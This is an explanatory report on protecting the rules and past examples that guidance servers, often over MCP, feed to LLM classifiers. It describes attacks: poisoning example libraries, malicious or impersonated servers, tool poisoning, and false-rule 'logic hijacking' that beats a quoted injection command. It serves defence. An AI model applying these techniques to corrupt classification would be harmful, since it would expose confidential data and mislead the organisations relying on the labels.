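# Protecting the rules and past examples that a language model retrieves to classify

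## What does a guidance server give a classifying model?

Organisations use large language models for routine classification, such as marking company documents by sensitivity, checking posts against a platform's policy and assigning customs codes to traded goods. "Classification" here means any sorting of this kind, including government secrecy marking. Many of these models get their criteria from a separate service, called a guidance server, when they classify an item. The server stores or fetches guidance and supplies the model with a few written rules that bear on the item, along with a few earlier items and the categories they received. Guidance also has older forms, such as the security classification guides that government officials use to decide what to mark secret.

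Keeping guidance outside the model makes the criteria easy to change. It also creates a security problem, because anyone who can change what the server returns can change the decisions without modifying the model.

### Models, prompts and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the prompt, the input text to which the model responds, changes from one use to the next. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe two ways of setting up a classification task through the prompt alone, without changing the weights. The simpler way is to put the text of a policy in front of the content and ask for a verdict. The other adds examples of content that breaks the policy and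 content that does not, which is called in-context learning.

A large company may have hundreds of rules and tens of thousands of past decisions, too many to usefully include in a prompt. Palla and colleagues cite research in which models did worse as their inputs grew, well before they reached their maximum length. So the system has to select the few rules and examples that matter for the item being classified. For past examples, the usual method is retrieval by similarity. A second, smaller model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The server computes the embeddings of its stored examples ahead of time. When a new item comes in, the server computes its embedding and finds the stored examples with the nearest embeddings.

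To find the "nearest" examples, some systems compute the distance between two embeddings u and v as √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)², where smaller is closer. Others use the cosine, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. When engineers combine a search like this with a language model, they call it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search normally compares the content of stored examples and not their categories, so an old document with the wrong category is as easy to retrieve as one with the right one.

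The alternative is to train the criteria into the model. Human annotators label many items according to the policy, and engineers then train a model on the labels. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, took this approach with 78,358 training samples in seven categories, including confidential, financial and medical material. The resulting model classified 95.0% of 1,000 test documents correctly, while commercial models given only a prompt scored between 75.4% and 79.9%. But to change what counts as "confidential" in such a model, a company would have to prepare new samples and train again, whereas it could just edit a sentence if the criteria were in the prompt.

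Palla and colleagues identify a drawback to that convenience. In a training set with thousands of labelled examples, scattered misreadings of the policy tend to average out. A prompt has no such redundancy, so its wording must convey the policy's full meaning. They also cite experiments in which trivial format changes, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points, noticeably shifted a model's output. A change to the substance of a rule therefore deserves at least as much attention as a change to its layout.

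### One document, from arrival to label

The running example is an invented company whose labelling service marks 20,000 documents a day as Public, Internal or Confidential. For each document, the service fetches three rules and five past examples. Rule 12, which makes unreleased financial results Confidential, applies to about 1% of the documents, or 200 a day.

Suppose an employee in the finance department saves a draft table of quarterly earnings.

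1. The document store passes the draft to the host, the application that runs the labelling service.
2. The host sends a query to the guidance server. The query may contain the draft's full text or a short description of it.
3. The server searches its store and selects three rules and five past examples. If the search works well, Rule 12 is among the rules, and the examples include something like last quarter's draft with the label Confidential.
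4. The host builds the prompt. It starts with a fixed instruction that names the three categories, adds the eight pieces of guidance and puts the new draft at the end.
5. The model returns one word: Confidential.
6. The host writes that word into the document's record, and the file-sharing system uses it to determine who can open the draft.

The model receives only what the host assembled in the fourth step. Its weights hold no copy of Rule 12, so it can't check the version in the prompt against the original. If the server leaves Rule 12 out, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. People can't read everything the server sends either, because it sends out 60,000 copies of rules and 100,000 copies of examples on an ordinary day, and a new document arrives about every four seconds, day and night.

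The company could attach a standard computer security tool to Rule 12, either a content hash or a digital signature. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. A digital signature is a code, made with a private key, that lets anyone confirm who approved the data and that the data are unaltered. Neither shows whether the rule is correct, so a mistaken rule can still have a valid signature.

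### How the Model Context Protocol connects the parts

The host and the guidance server need a common message format. The open standard most often used for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language-model applications to outside data and software. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version is still in force in December 2026, since the project's roadmap schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

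The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. A host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. The invented company's host might run one client for the guidance server and another for the document store. By design, a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the host combines the material. Only the host therefore has the document, the guidance and the model's answer together. The guidance server has a record of the guidance it sent but does not receive the resulting label.

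Each request also carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities, and the protocol keeps no session between requests. A company can therefore handle heavy traffic by running several copies of its guidance server and letting any of them answer. Two documents classified a second apart may then get their guidance from different machines, so all the copies need to hold the same rules.

A server can offer guidance in two forms that matter here. One is a resource, a piece of data with its own address, which a client reads on request. For example, rule 12 could be a resource at "guidance://rules/12". Under the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host application determines how to use the resources it reads and may include them automatically. A resource can optionally carry the date it was last modified.

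The other form is a tool, a function that the server runs with arguments supplied by the caller. A search for similar past documents fits this form because the results depend on the new document. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and call them on its own. It also allows other arrangements, and there is good reason for a labelling service to have the host call the search tool for every document, so that the lookup always happens and the query always has the same form. A model left to make the call might skip the lookup or phrase the query badly. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but asking someone to confirm each lookup is hardly realistic at 20,000 documents a day.

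A tool can return its results as plain text or as structured data with named fields. For structured data, the server may publish a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value each field holds, and the client should check results against it. This check catches a past example with no category, but not one labeled "Internal" that should be "Confidential", since both are valid values.

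A host can follow the same six steps with an ordinary database query instead of MCP, and the question of whether to trust the returned guidance stays the same.

### How much of the decision rests on the guidance

The clearest working examples come from content moderation, which means policing what people post or generate on a platform. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point to two models built to take criteria as input: Meta's Llama Guard, which labels posts as safe or unsafe under a supplied list of harms, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which works through a policy written by the developer and returns a decision with an explanation. They see the appeal of changing a moderation system by editing a sentence, but deny that the edit guarantees the behaviour. A moderation policy is one layer in a stack of instructions, and the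 company that made the model has usually placed its own instructions above it. A written rule therefore strongly influences the outcome without fully determining it, and the model may fail to follow the rule whether it is correct or false.

Past examples can serve the same purpose as rules. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system built at Meta around a library of 7,050 example prompts, each stored with a safe or unsafe label, a written explanation and an embedding. For every new prompt, the system fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and passes them to a language model trained for this task. The model produces a single token (a word or fragment of a word), and the system uses the probability of "unsafe" as its score.

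Chen and colleagues tested how much the library alone could change the results, using a collection of prompts unlike those the system had trained on. Their score combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the system flags. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.229 with the original library and 0.791 after they supplied examples from a second library of 1,691 entries, without retraining. Some of the new examples came from a held-out portion of the same collection as the test prompts. Because they matched the test prompts so closely, the improvement is probably near the upper end of what editing the library can achieve.

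The main advantage is speed. Edits to the Class-RAG library take effect in minutes to hours, while retraining takes several days to weeks. The training run needed less than 3.5 hours of graphics-processor time, so most of the delay presumably comes from collecting and labelling data and trying out models. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in Google's advertising business, designed to enforce policy against new kinds of violation within days.

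*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform RedNote, in which stored examples determine the label and no language model makes the final judgement. A model first condenses each post into a structured summary that keeps the suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar past cases in its library. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its stored label if the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

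Suppose ten cases qualify, six labeled "high-risk" and four "mid-risk", so the post is classified as high-risk. If an editor changes two of the six labels to "mid-risk", the vote becomes four to six and the same post is classified as mid-risk. The designers intend policy changes to work this way. To test this, they collected 50,000 posts and held back 5,000 of them as the test set. A policy revision had moved 10,000 of the 50,000 to a different risk level. After they updated the library, average precision across the four levels was 82.9%, compared with 84.6% under the original policy, and recall was 82.8%, compared with 83.9%. But when a language model kept receiving examples from the old library, its precision on mid-risk posts fell from 64.6% to 47.6%.

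Lu and colleagues also tested these posts on a version of Class-RAG, which they say has an editable library too. Its average precision dropped from 79.5% to 66.0% after the policy change. A plausible explanation is that its classifier had learned the old policy in training, and the examples in the prompt only partly overrode it. If so, the two designs involve a trade-off. A trained classifier slows down legitimate corrections to the library but may also weaken the effect of false ones, whereas CaseLaw passes on both in full. CaseLaw's designers acknowledge that its performance depends on the accuracy, balance and freshness of its library. They advise against storing many near-identical cases, because a labelling error shared by those cases could outweigh the other cases in a vote.

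Customs classification relies on rules more than on precedent. Nearly every traded product has a code under the Harmonized System, an international list that more than 200 customs administrations use. Legal notes attached to the list determine which code takes priority. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, give the example of a plastic filament, 1.75 mm thick and made of polylactic acid. The notes for the plastics chapter put form ahead of material, so the filament belongs under the heading for plastic monofilaments rather than the one for its polymer. A model without the relevant note in its prompt will tend to choose the polymer's code.

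Before classifying any products, their system breaks the notes in the Chinese tariff into clauses that include goods in a chapter, exclude them or set priorities, and builds a searchable index of the whole tariff. Each product then goes through six fixed stages. The first extracts attributes such as material and use, and the second retrieves about 40 candidate headings. The next two rank the candidates, cutting them to ten and then to three. The fifth finds the detailed subheading, and the last scores the result and cites the notes behind it. The system consults the relevant notes in the second ranking, where a single exclusion clause can lower an otherwise strong candidate. The system's first choice matched the reference code to six digits for 64.2% of 632 test products.

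The developers build this index once for each version of the tariff. When the government revises the tariff, typically once a year with some notices in between, the developers re-index only the affected chapters and headings. The model uses only the index, not the official publication, so an error in the index would affect its decisions even if the published tariff were correct.

### What a wrong label does

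A customs code determines import duty and whether controls on exports with military uses apply. Zhang and colleagues note that a wrong code can lead to back payments, held shipments and civil penalties. In moderation, a wrong label usually leaves a harmful post up or takes a harmless one down. The damage from a mislabeled document depends on what other systems do with the label.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which labels control access directly. A gate stands between an organisation's documents and an AI assistant that answers staff questions. For each request, the gate checks the requester's role and the document's label, but never the document's content. It uses two parts of the label, the list of roles that may read the document and the sensitivity tier. For tiers such as clinical or financial records, the requester needs both a permitted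 role and an authorised relationship with the person the record concerns. A nurse, for instance, must be assigned to the patient. The "public" and "internal" tiers don't require such a relationship.

In their test, the gate followed the written policy for all 2,520 combinations of requester and document. But if a document has the wrong label, the gate enforces the wrong rule just as consistently. If a patient's record is mislabeled "internal", for example, the gate skips one of its two checks, and every nurse whose role is on the list can read the record.

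Language models often mislabeled documents even when nobody interfered. The models that Thornton and colleagues tested chose the correct tier for 78% to 86% of documents, and one gave the correct list of roles for only 23%. When each model labeled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed from run to run. Because some wrong labels are normal, a few more caused by altered guidance would not stand out.

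At the invented company, the file-sharing system opens Internal documents to all staff and restricts Confidential ones to named people. If someone changed Rule 12 so that unreleased financial results counted as Internal, and the model followed the new wording, every employee could read up to 200 additional documents a day containing unpublished earnings figures, even though the file-sharing system was working as designed.

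## How can an attacker change the guidance, and what can access control prevent?

An attacker who wants the invented company's earnings drafts marked Internal can change the text of a rule, the category stored with a past example, or the selection of records that the guidance server returns to the host. Rewriting Rule 12 is the most direct method. Changing the label on last quarter's draft from Confidential to Internal gives the model a false precedent. If the server stops returning Rule 12, the model has to classify the draft using only the examples and its training.

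An attacker can change the guidance in five main ways: write to the store, change the server's code, replace the server with another, get false decisions saved as examples, or misuse an editor's legitimate rights. These routes matter only if the host is not compromised, because an attacker who controls the host can write any label without changing the guidance.

Access control means deciding which people and programs can read or change each resource, and enforcing that decision. It needs authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. It works well against outsiders, but much less well against people and programs that already have the rights they need for an attack.

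### Writing to the guidance store

An attacker with write access to the store can change rule text and labels directly. They can also influence which rules and examples are retrieved, by deleting a rule or adding examples that closely resemble the documents they care about. The server then returns false records while working normally.

An attacker could use stolen credentials to change the guidance. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 entries in six public registries, where developers list MCP servers for others to install. One registry, mcp.so, lets developers post sample configurations. In 5,659 of these, Li and Gao found nine access tokens for GitHub, where nearly all the listed developers keep their code. Some owners had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own tokens. Five of the nine still worked in July 2025,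 and anyone who copied one could have gained write access to the owner's public repositories. When Li and Gao collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired. One leak in about 630 configurations is a low rate, but if a company keeps its rules as files in a repository, a single leaked token could let an attacker change them.

Some servers don't require a credential. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry in August 2026 and flagged 9.57% for settings that accept connections from any network address, switch off authentication or let any website call the server. A manual check of 42 flagged cases confirmed 30, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. Because the scan examined only code, it shows that a server could be open, not that anyone gained access. The registry consists largely of community projects,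 so an internal guidance server may be better or worse protected.

The simplest defence is to give the guidance server a database account that can search records but not add, change or delete them, since the server only has to read. An attacker who takes over the search function then can't use that account to rewrite Rule 12 in the store. Editing should be done in a separate program with its own logins, at an address the host cannot reach. Each token should expire quickly and give access to only one store. Together these measures keep out people with no credential and limit what someone can do with a stolen one.

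### Changing the server's code

An attacker who changes the server's code can alter all three things at once, and can do so for only some requests. For example, the changed code might return the true Rule 12 to an administrator and a false one to the labelling host. The store stays intact, so inspecting the stored rules would not reveal the attack.

The clearest public case of a malicious MCP server involved email rather than classification. Koi Security, a company that looks for malicious software packages, found it in "postmark-mcp", a package on the public JavaScript library npm. A developer had copied the code of an official server of the same name, published by the email company Postmark, and released 15 versions that worked as expected. The next version, 1.0.16, dated 17 September 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email. A company that had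 reviewed any of the earlier versions would have found nothing wrong. A similar one-line change would be enough to make a guidance server replace a label in its replies.

Updates often arrive without anyone deciding to install them. Li and Gao note that npx, a common command for starting servers, fetches the newest version each time if the configuration includes the "latest" tag. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 40.6% had changed silently, with a new description or destination but the same identifiers. Most of those servers had new descriptions, and many of the edits were probably harmless. But the registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so users can't use it to check whether a tool's behaviour has changed. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

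Access control helps when the company installs the server. The company can let only a small group deploy it, require a second person to approve each new version, and install a fixed version instead of always taking the latest. It can also run the server in an environment with no access to other files and only the outgoing connections it needs. A read-only database account is less useful here because it stops malicious code from damaging the store but not from altering a rule after reading it and returning the altered version.

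### Impersonating the server

An impostor server supplies its own text and labels and chooses which to return. Public names are a weak defence against impostors. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, leaving account names that anyone could register. In another 304 cases, the owner had renamed the account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one until someone else claims the old name. On npm, they found 408 groups of packages that shared a base name and differed only in a prefix or suffix such as "-mcp", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. These are opportunities for impersonation, and many of the similar names are surely innocent.

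Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their registry name while their address moved to a different host computer. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol sends no notice of the change.

A single application can also mix up tools from different servers. Li and Gao connected two servers to Cursor, an AI code editor, and gave each a tool with the same name. Cursor always called the tool from whichever server came first in its configuration file, even when the model had chosen the other. If a labelling host had the same flaw, a second server with an example-search tool of the same name could answer queries meant for the guidance server. A labelling host should connect only to the servers it needs and identify each tool by its server as well as its name.

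Ordinary web encryption confirms that the host reached the address it was given, but an attacker can get a valid certificate for an address they own. The host therefore needs its own list of approved servers, which only administrators can edit. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter version built by the company Enclawed. Each server publishes a short signed statement of its identity and the highest level of data sensitivity it may handle. Before using the server, the host checks that it trusts the signer, that the signer may vouch for that level, and that the level is high enough for the data. If the statement lists permitted addresses, the host checks the server's address too. It then allows only the tools on a fixed list and records each decision in a log that reveals tampering.

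The sensitivity check suits a guidance server because each query may contain the full text of a Confidential draft. In Enclawed's own tests, the host rejected every forged statement and every disguised request for a forbidden tool. But the host doesn't check what an approved server returns, so that server could still send a false rule. No published design appears to treat false classification guidance as the threat and combine access control, integrity checks, query logging and version control to counter it, though Metere's comes closest.

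### What a malicious server can achieve

If an attacker changes a server's code or impersonates the server, the host is connected to a server that returns false information. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, built twelve such servers, one for each type of attack they had identified. They ran each attack 15 times on every combination of three host applications and five models in use in mid-2025.

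The attack that returned malicious content from a tool succeeded in every trial, across all ten combinations. The hosts put the tool's output into the model's context without filtering it, and the models passed it on to the user. Attacks using altered resources succeeded in 67.8% of trials on average, across the six combinations that supported resources. They never succeeded against OpenAI's o3, but against Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded in every trial on one host and in 13.3% on another. Zhao and colleagues attributed the difference between the two hosts to the first passing the resource along as a text file and the second inserting it into the user's message.

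None of these tests involved classification, so the percentages do not predict how often a false rule would flip a classification. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, the altered resource was a system log with an added note that any security problems had already been resolved. A model might well detect that note as suspicious, but a false version of Rule 12 is harder to detect because it looks like any other rule.

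Zhao and colleagues also generated 120 malicious servers and ran two popular security scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, caught four, all with suspicious tool descriptions. The other, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the server's code. It did better overall but caught only two of the ten servers that returned malicious tool output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Such a scanner would be even less effective against false guidance in a database, because the server's code may contain nothing malicious.

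### Saving the model's own decisions as examples

Some systems could save each decision as a new past example, which keeps the library current with little effort. Doing so also lets anyone who can submit a document affect the guidance, even if they have no permissions on the store. An attacker can't change rule text this way, but can add examples with false labels, which the system will retrieve when a similar document arrives.

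Ordinary mistakes cause this problem even without an attacker. If the invented company's model were right 86% of the time, like the best one in Thornton and colleagues' test, and the company saved every decision, the library would gain 2,800 wrong examples a day. An attacker could add more by submitting many variants of one document until some received the label the attacker wanted. This follows from how such a library works and is not a measured result, but the remedy takes little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway.

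The company should treat saving a decision as an edit to the guidance. The host can put its decisions in a holding area that the server doesn't search, and a person can move selected ones into the library. Buttons that let users correct a label need the same treatment, because users whose corrections go into the library are in effect editing the guidance. The library doesn't need all 20,000 of a day's decisions, which would be too many to review. A reviewer who approved 50 a day would take 141 days to approve 7,050 examples, the number in Meta's Class-RAG library.

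### Misuse by an authorised editor

An editor who has a valid login and a legitimate reason to be in the system can change rules and labels. They may hold a grudge, have taken a bribe, or have believed a false request from someone else. Adding a small exception to a rule can do as much damage as reversing it. For example, if Rule 12 exempted "drafts circulated for comment", it would no longer cover many of the earnings drafts it was written for, and the edit would look like routine maintenance.

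Restricting editors to their own subject limits how much one person can change. Requiring approval from someone else is a stronger measure, but two people can still collude, and a hurried approver may approve changes without checking them. Showing the approver the old and new wording side by side helps, as does showing how many documents the rule affects, which is 200 a day for Rule 12.

### A workable division of rights

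The following arrangement puts these measures together. Each row is a separate login, and no person or program should hold two of them.

| Person or program | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The guidance returned for each item | Nothing |
| Guidance server | Approved guidance | Nothing in the store |
| Editor | Guidance in their own subject | Drafts only |
| Approver | Drafts and the current guidance | The approval status of other people's drafts |
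| Publishing program | Approved drafts | The store, but only to copy in an approved draft |
| Administrator | Server code and settings | Code and settings, with a second person's approval |

Suppose the finance department wants to extend Rule 12 to sales forecasts. An editor in finance writes the draft, and an approver in the legal department compares it with the current rule and accepts it. The publishing program checks that the editor and approver are different people before it copies the new text into the store. The guidance server then returns that text but cannot approve it. The server handles requests all day and is the part most exposed to attack. If it could also mark guidance as approved, an attacker who took it over could approve false rules, and every later check would accept them.

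Changes to search settings need approval too, because they can change which guidance reaches the prompt without editing any of it. For example, an administrator could cut the number of rules returned from three to one or switch embedding models. The database also needs an administrator, who can usually bypass the publishing program. Access control can't fully prevent this, which is one reason to have the host check signatures as well.

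Requiring approval slows edits, and fast edits are a main reason for keeping guidance outside the model. A moderation team facing a new kind of abuse can't wait a week for approval. It can keep two people on call and let urgent rules expire after a few days unless someone approves them in the usual way.

### A precedent in government secrecy marking

The US government has a comparable arrangement for officials, who mark documents according to security classification guides. These guides list items of information and the level of secrecy each one needs. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), only an "original classification authority" can approve a guide. This is a senior official authorised in writing by the Secretary of Defense, the under secretary for intelligence and security or the head of a military department.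 The approver must be able to classify information at the highest level in the guide, and must either be responsible for the information or be the organisation's senior security official. The manual limits these authorities to the minimum number needed and requires a yearly review of who holds the power.

The manual requires the authority's signature for changes to what is classified, to its level or duration, or to wording that would alter how people interpret an entry, but not for corrections to spelling, punctuation or spacing. This division is sensible for human readers but riskier for language models, because formatting alone can shift a model's output, as Palla and colleagues noted. A company would do better to send every edit to an approver.

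The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) describes a process at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that is similar to the editor and approver roles above. Staff proposed changes through an online tool, a working group managed the proposals, and the classification authority made the decision. The agency published each decision after the authority approved it, and issued a new edition of the whole guide about every six months. Each change took weeks or months, which is fast for secrecy rules but slow for content moderation.

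At the end of the 2022 review, 1,591 of the department's 1,810 guides were electronic, but only 202 (about 11%) were machine-readable. The share has probably risen, since the 2025 manual requires authorities to supply a machine-readable copy of each guide. The copy must match the human-readable guide and add nothing new. A guidance server needs the same rule, because an approver reads the written policy while the model receives a converted version, and errors or deliberate changes can enter during conversion.

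None of this shows that the department uses retrieved guides to mark documents automatically. Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified documents for their September 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. They suggested adding official guidelines, possibly by retrieval, as future research.

### Why reading the guidance is also a risk

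The manual prohibits public release of classification guides, even unclassified ones, on the grounds that many harmless entries, read together, may reveal what the department considers critical. A company's library of past examples exposes sensitive information more directly, because anyone who can browse it can read the documents labeled Confidential, such as last quarter's earnings draft.

People who know the rules can also word items to get the classification they want. An employee who wants to share an earnings draft widely might learn that Rule 12 applies to "unreleased financial results" and present the figures as a planning exercise. A spammer who knows the similarity thresholds in a system such as CaseLaw can reword a post until it scores just below them. Integrity checks would not detect either tactic because the guidance itself is unchanged.

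Keeping rules secret has limits, though. Importers need the legal notes to the tariff, and users of a platform can reasonably expect to know what it forbids. Anyone who can submit items and see their labels can work out much of a secret rule by trial and error. It makes more sense to publish the general criteria and restrict access to the past examples, numerical thresholds and detailed exceptions. The host should receive only the few records it needs for each item, and the company should limit how often one person can resubmit a similar document.

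### How well MCP software supports these controls

All of these restrictions depend on the server identifying the caller. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol in May 2026. According to its report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol leaves it to developers to connect a session to an identity, and many leave out authentication altogether. Those who include it often fail to separate the rights to create, read, update and delete. On such a server, a host that should only read guidance may be able to rewrite it.

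The agency also found that a server's capabilities or data access can often change after approval without triggering a new review. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. Logs were often missing or recorded only minimal operating data, which makes incidents hard to trace. The protocol did not require access tokens to expire and lacked ways to isolate one task's data from another's. The agency's warnings about hijacked sessions are somewhat outdated, because the July 2026 version of the protocol keeps no session between requests.

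It also covers overload. If the guidance server stops responding and the host continues without the rules, the effect is the same as if someone had deleted them. The host should hold the document until guidance is available.

The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose maintained projects, review their code strictly and run servers locally where possible.
2. Set clear boundaries between components with different levels of trust, keep private data on local servers and filter outgoing connections.
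3. Check the parameters of every request against a schema, expected ranges and the intended context.
4. Run tools in a restricted environment with only the file and network access they need.
5. Sign messages and give them expiry times, so that nobody can alter them or replay old ones.
6. Treat every tool's output as untrusted, even from a component that has passed review, and filter it before the next step.
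7. Log every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.
8. Keep an inventory of servers and their versions, and fix known flaws.
9. Scan the network regularly for open, vulnerable or unapproved servers.

For a guidance server, the fourth recommendation supports the read-only account, and the ninth helps find impostors. The sixth is right in principle, but a false rule can pass all the filters it lists, which check for excessive length, forbidden keywords and hidden instructions. The NSA does not ask for a second person to approve the data that a server returns. Its recommendations cover servers of every kind, many of which return weather reports or search results that nobody could approve in advance.

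### Which part of the system can address each risk

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a beta top ten for MCP. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) assigns each of the ten risks to the layer that can best address it. The server layer is the server's own code, the gateway layer is shared infrastructure that can observe several servers, and the protocol layer covers problems that would require a change to MCP itself. The paper also rates confidence in the available controls. "High" means that a test can prove the control works and an attacker can't get around it without finding a bug. "Low" means that the control depends on how a model interprets text. The last column below shows how each risk applies to guidance.

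| Risk | Main layer | Confidence | What it could mean for guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Server | High | A stolen login for the store |
| Growing permissions | Server | High | A server that can write as well as read |
| Weak authentication and authorisation | Server | High | Edits by people with no right to make them |
| Supply chain tampering | Server | Medium | Changed server code |
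| Command injection | Server | Medium | An attacker running commands on the server |
| Lack of audit records | Gateway | Medium | Changes that nobody can trace |
| Shadow servers | Gateway | Medium | An unapproved server that supplies guidance |
| Tool poisoning | Protocol | Low | False or misleading replies |
| Prompt injection | Protocol | Low | Orders hidden in a rule or an example |
| Over-sharing of context | Protocol | Low | Confidential examples reaching the wrong people |

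Krakauer and Schaad checked the ratings against one company's file-transfer server, during a project they took part in. The token checks and permission limits worked as expected. Tagging content with its origin failed because the protocol cannot carry or recognise such tags. The ratings are informed judgements, since they were checked against only one case and without measured attack rates.

The ratings do support securing access rights first, since the three risks closest to unauthorised editing all have controls rated "high". The low rating for tool poisoning is probably too pessimistic for guidance, because Krakauer and Schaad wrote for server developers and did not evaluate defences in the host. A labelling host, unlike a general-purpose assistant, can know in advance what a correct reply will contain, because someone approved every rule and example before the server returned it. The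 host can compare the reply with the approved version and doesn't need a model to judge whether it looks suspicious. That comparison would catch a server that returned altered guidance, but not a false rule that an approver had accepted.

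## What happens when the model is given a false rule?

A false rule misstates which items belong in which category. A rule can be false in at least five ways, and in each case it can still read like ordinary policy. The examples in this table are invented, except the fourth, which reverses the real tariff note on plastic filament.

| Kind of change | True rule | False version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
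| Changed definition | "Financial results" covers all revenue and profit figures | It covers audited figures only | Unaudited drafts lose their protection |
| Added exception | Unreleased financial results are Confidential | They become Internal once the quarter has closed | Nearly every earnings draft becomes Internal |
| Moved threshold | Contracts above $50,000 are Confidential | Contracts above $5 million are Confidential | Most contracts become Internal |
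| Reversed precedence | Form decides the code before material does | Material decides before form | The filament gets its polymer's code |
| Outdated version | This year's tariff note | Last year's tariff note | Goods that have moved keep their old code |

The second row changes Rule 12 so that draft results from a closed quarter are open to all staff. These drafts are most sensitive in the weeks after the quarter ends, because accountants can't complete the results before then and companies usually publish them some weeks later. The new wording sounds reasonable because a closed quarter suggests finished business. Figures from a quarter still in progress stay Confidential, so a spot check with one of those would miss the error.

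### Why a false rule is harder to spot than instruction injection

Instruction injection hides an order to the model inside data, such as "disregard everything above." An order is out of place in a rule about earnings, so a filter can search for commanding language, and developers can train models to ignore orders that arrive in data. The false Rule 12 contains no order for these defenses to catch. The host's fixed instruction is already to apply whatever rules the model receives, so a model that marks the draft Internal is following the company's instructions.

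Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, compared the two approaches in question answering. They added one false document to a large collection and counted how often the system gave the attacker's answer. One type of document contained commands. The other, which they designed, presented the true answer as the earlier record and the false one as a recent correction. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five retrieved passages per question.

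A plausible update is often more effective than a command, but not always. The false correction succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact from Wikipedia, and the commands on 49%. On HotpotQA, where questions need several facts, the figures were 82% and 56%. The commands did better than the correction on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, by 48% to 40%, and a blunter contradiction succeeded on 60%.

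Rewording the retrieved passages before the model read them also had mixed effects. On MS MARCO, it cut the commands' success rate from 48% to 15% but left the false correction's at 39%. On Natural Questions, the false correction's success rate fell from 82% to 63%, still higher than the commands'.

The researchers also varied how the false document treated the true answer. On Natural Questions, the document succeeded 60% of the time when it never mentioned the true answer, 73% when it denied it, and 82% when it said it used to be true. The difference between 73% and 82% could be due to chance. An edited rule can easily present the original rule as outdated by keeping the original sentence and adding a revision.

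We can only infer how these results apply to classification, where the rates could be higher or lower. They could be lower because the attackers wrote each document for a single question, after sending the system six queries to learn which sources it trusted. A false rule has to work on many documents without that tailoring. But the rates could be higher because the true passages in these attacks stayed in the collection and could appear beside the false one. Someone who overwrites Rule 12 removes the true version, so the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts the false rule except past examples.

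### Tests with wrong category definitions

A few experiments have tested false definitions in classification. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models correct, slightly wrong and plainly wrong definitions for four tasks. One task, for example, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Under the correct definition of "entailment", the second sentence had to be necessarily true, but under the slightly wrong one it only had to be possibly true. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed a false definition would lose points. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

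GPT-4, the strongest of the four, declined to answer when the sentence task came with plainly wrong definitions. With slightly wrong ones, it answered and scored 0.83, the same as with correct ones. It seems to have relied on its existing knowledge of the task. When sorting posts into hate speech, offensive and normal content, GPT-4 answered every time, but its score fell from 0.44 with correct definitions to 0.36 with slightly wrong ones and 0.31 with plainly wrong ones.

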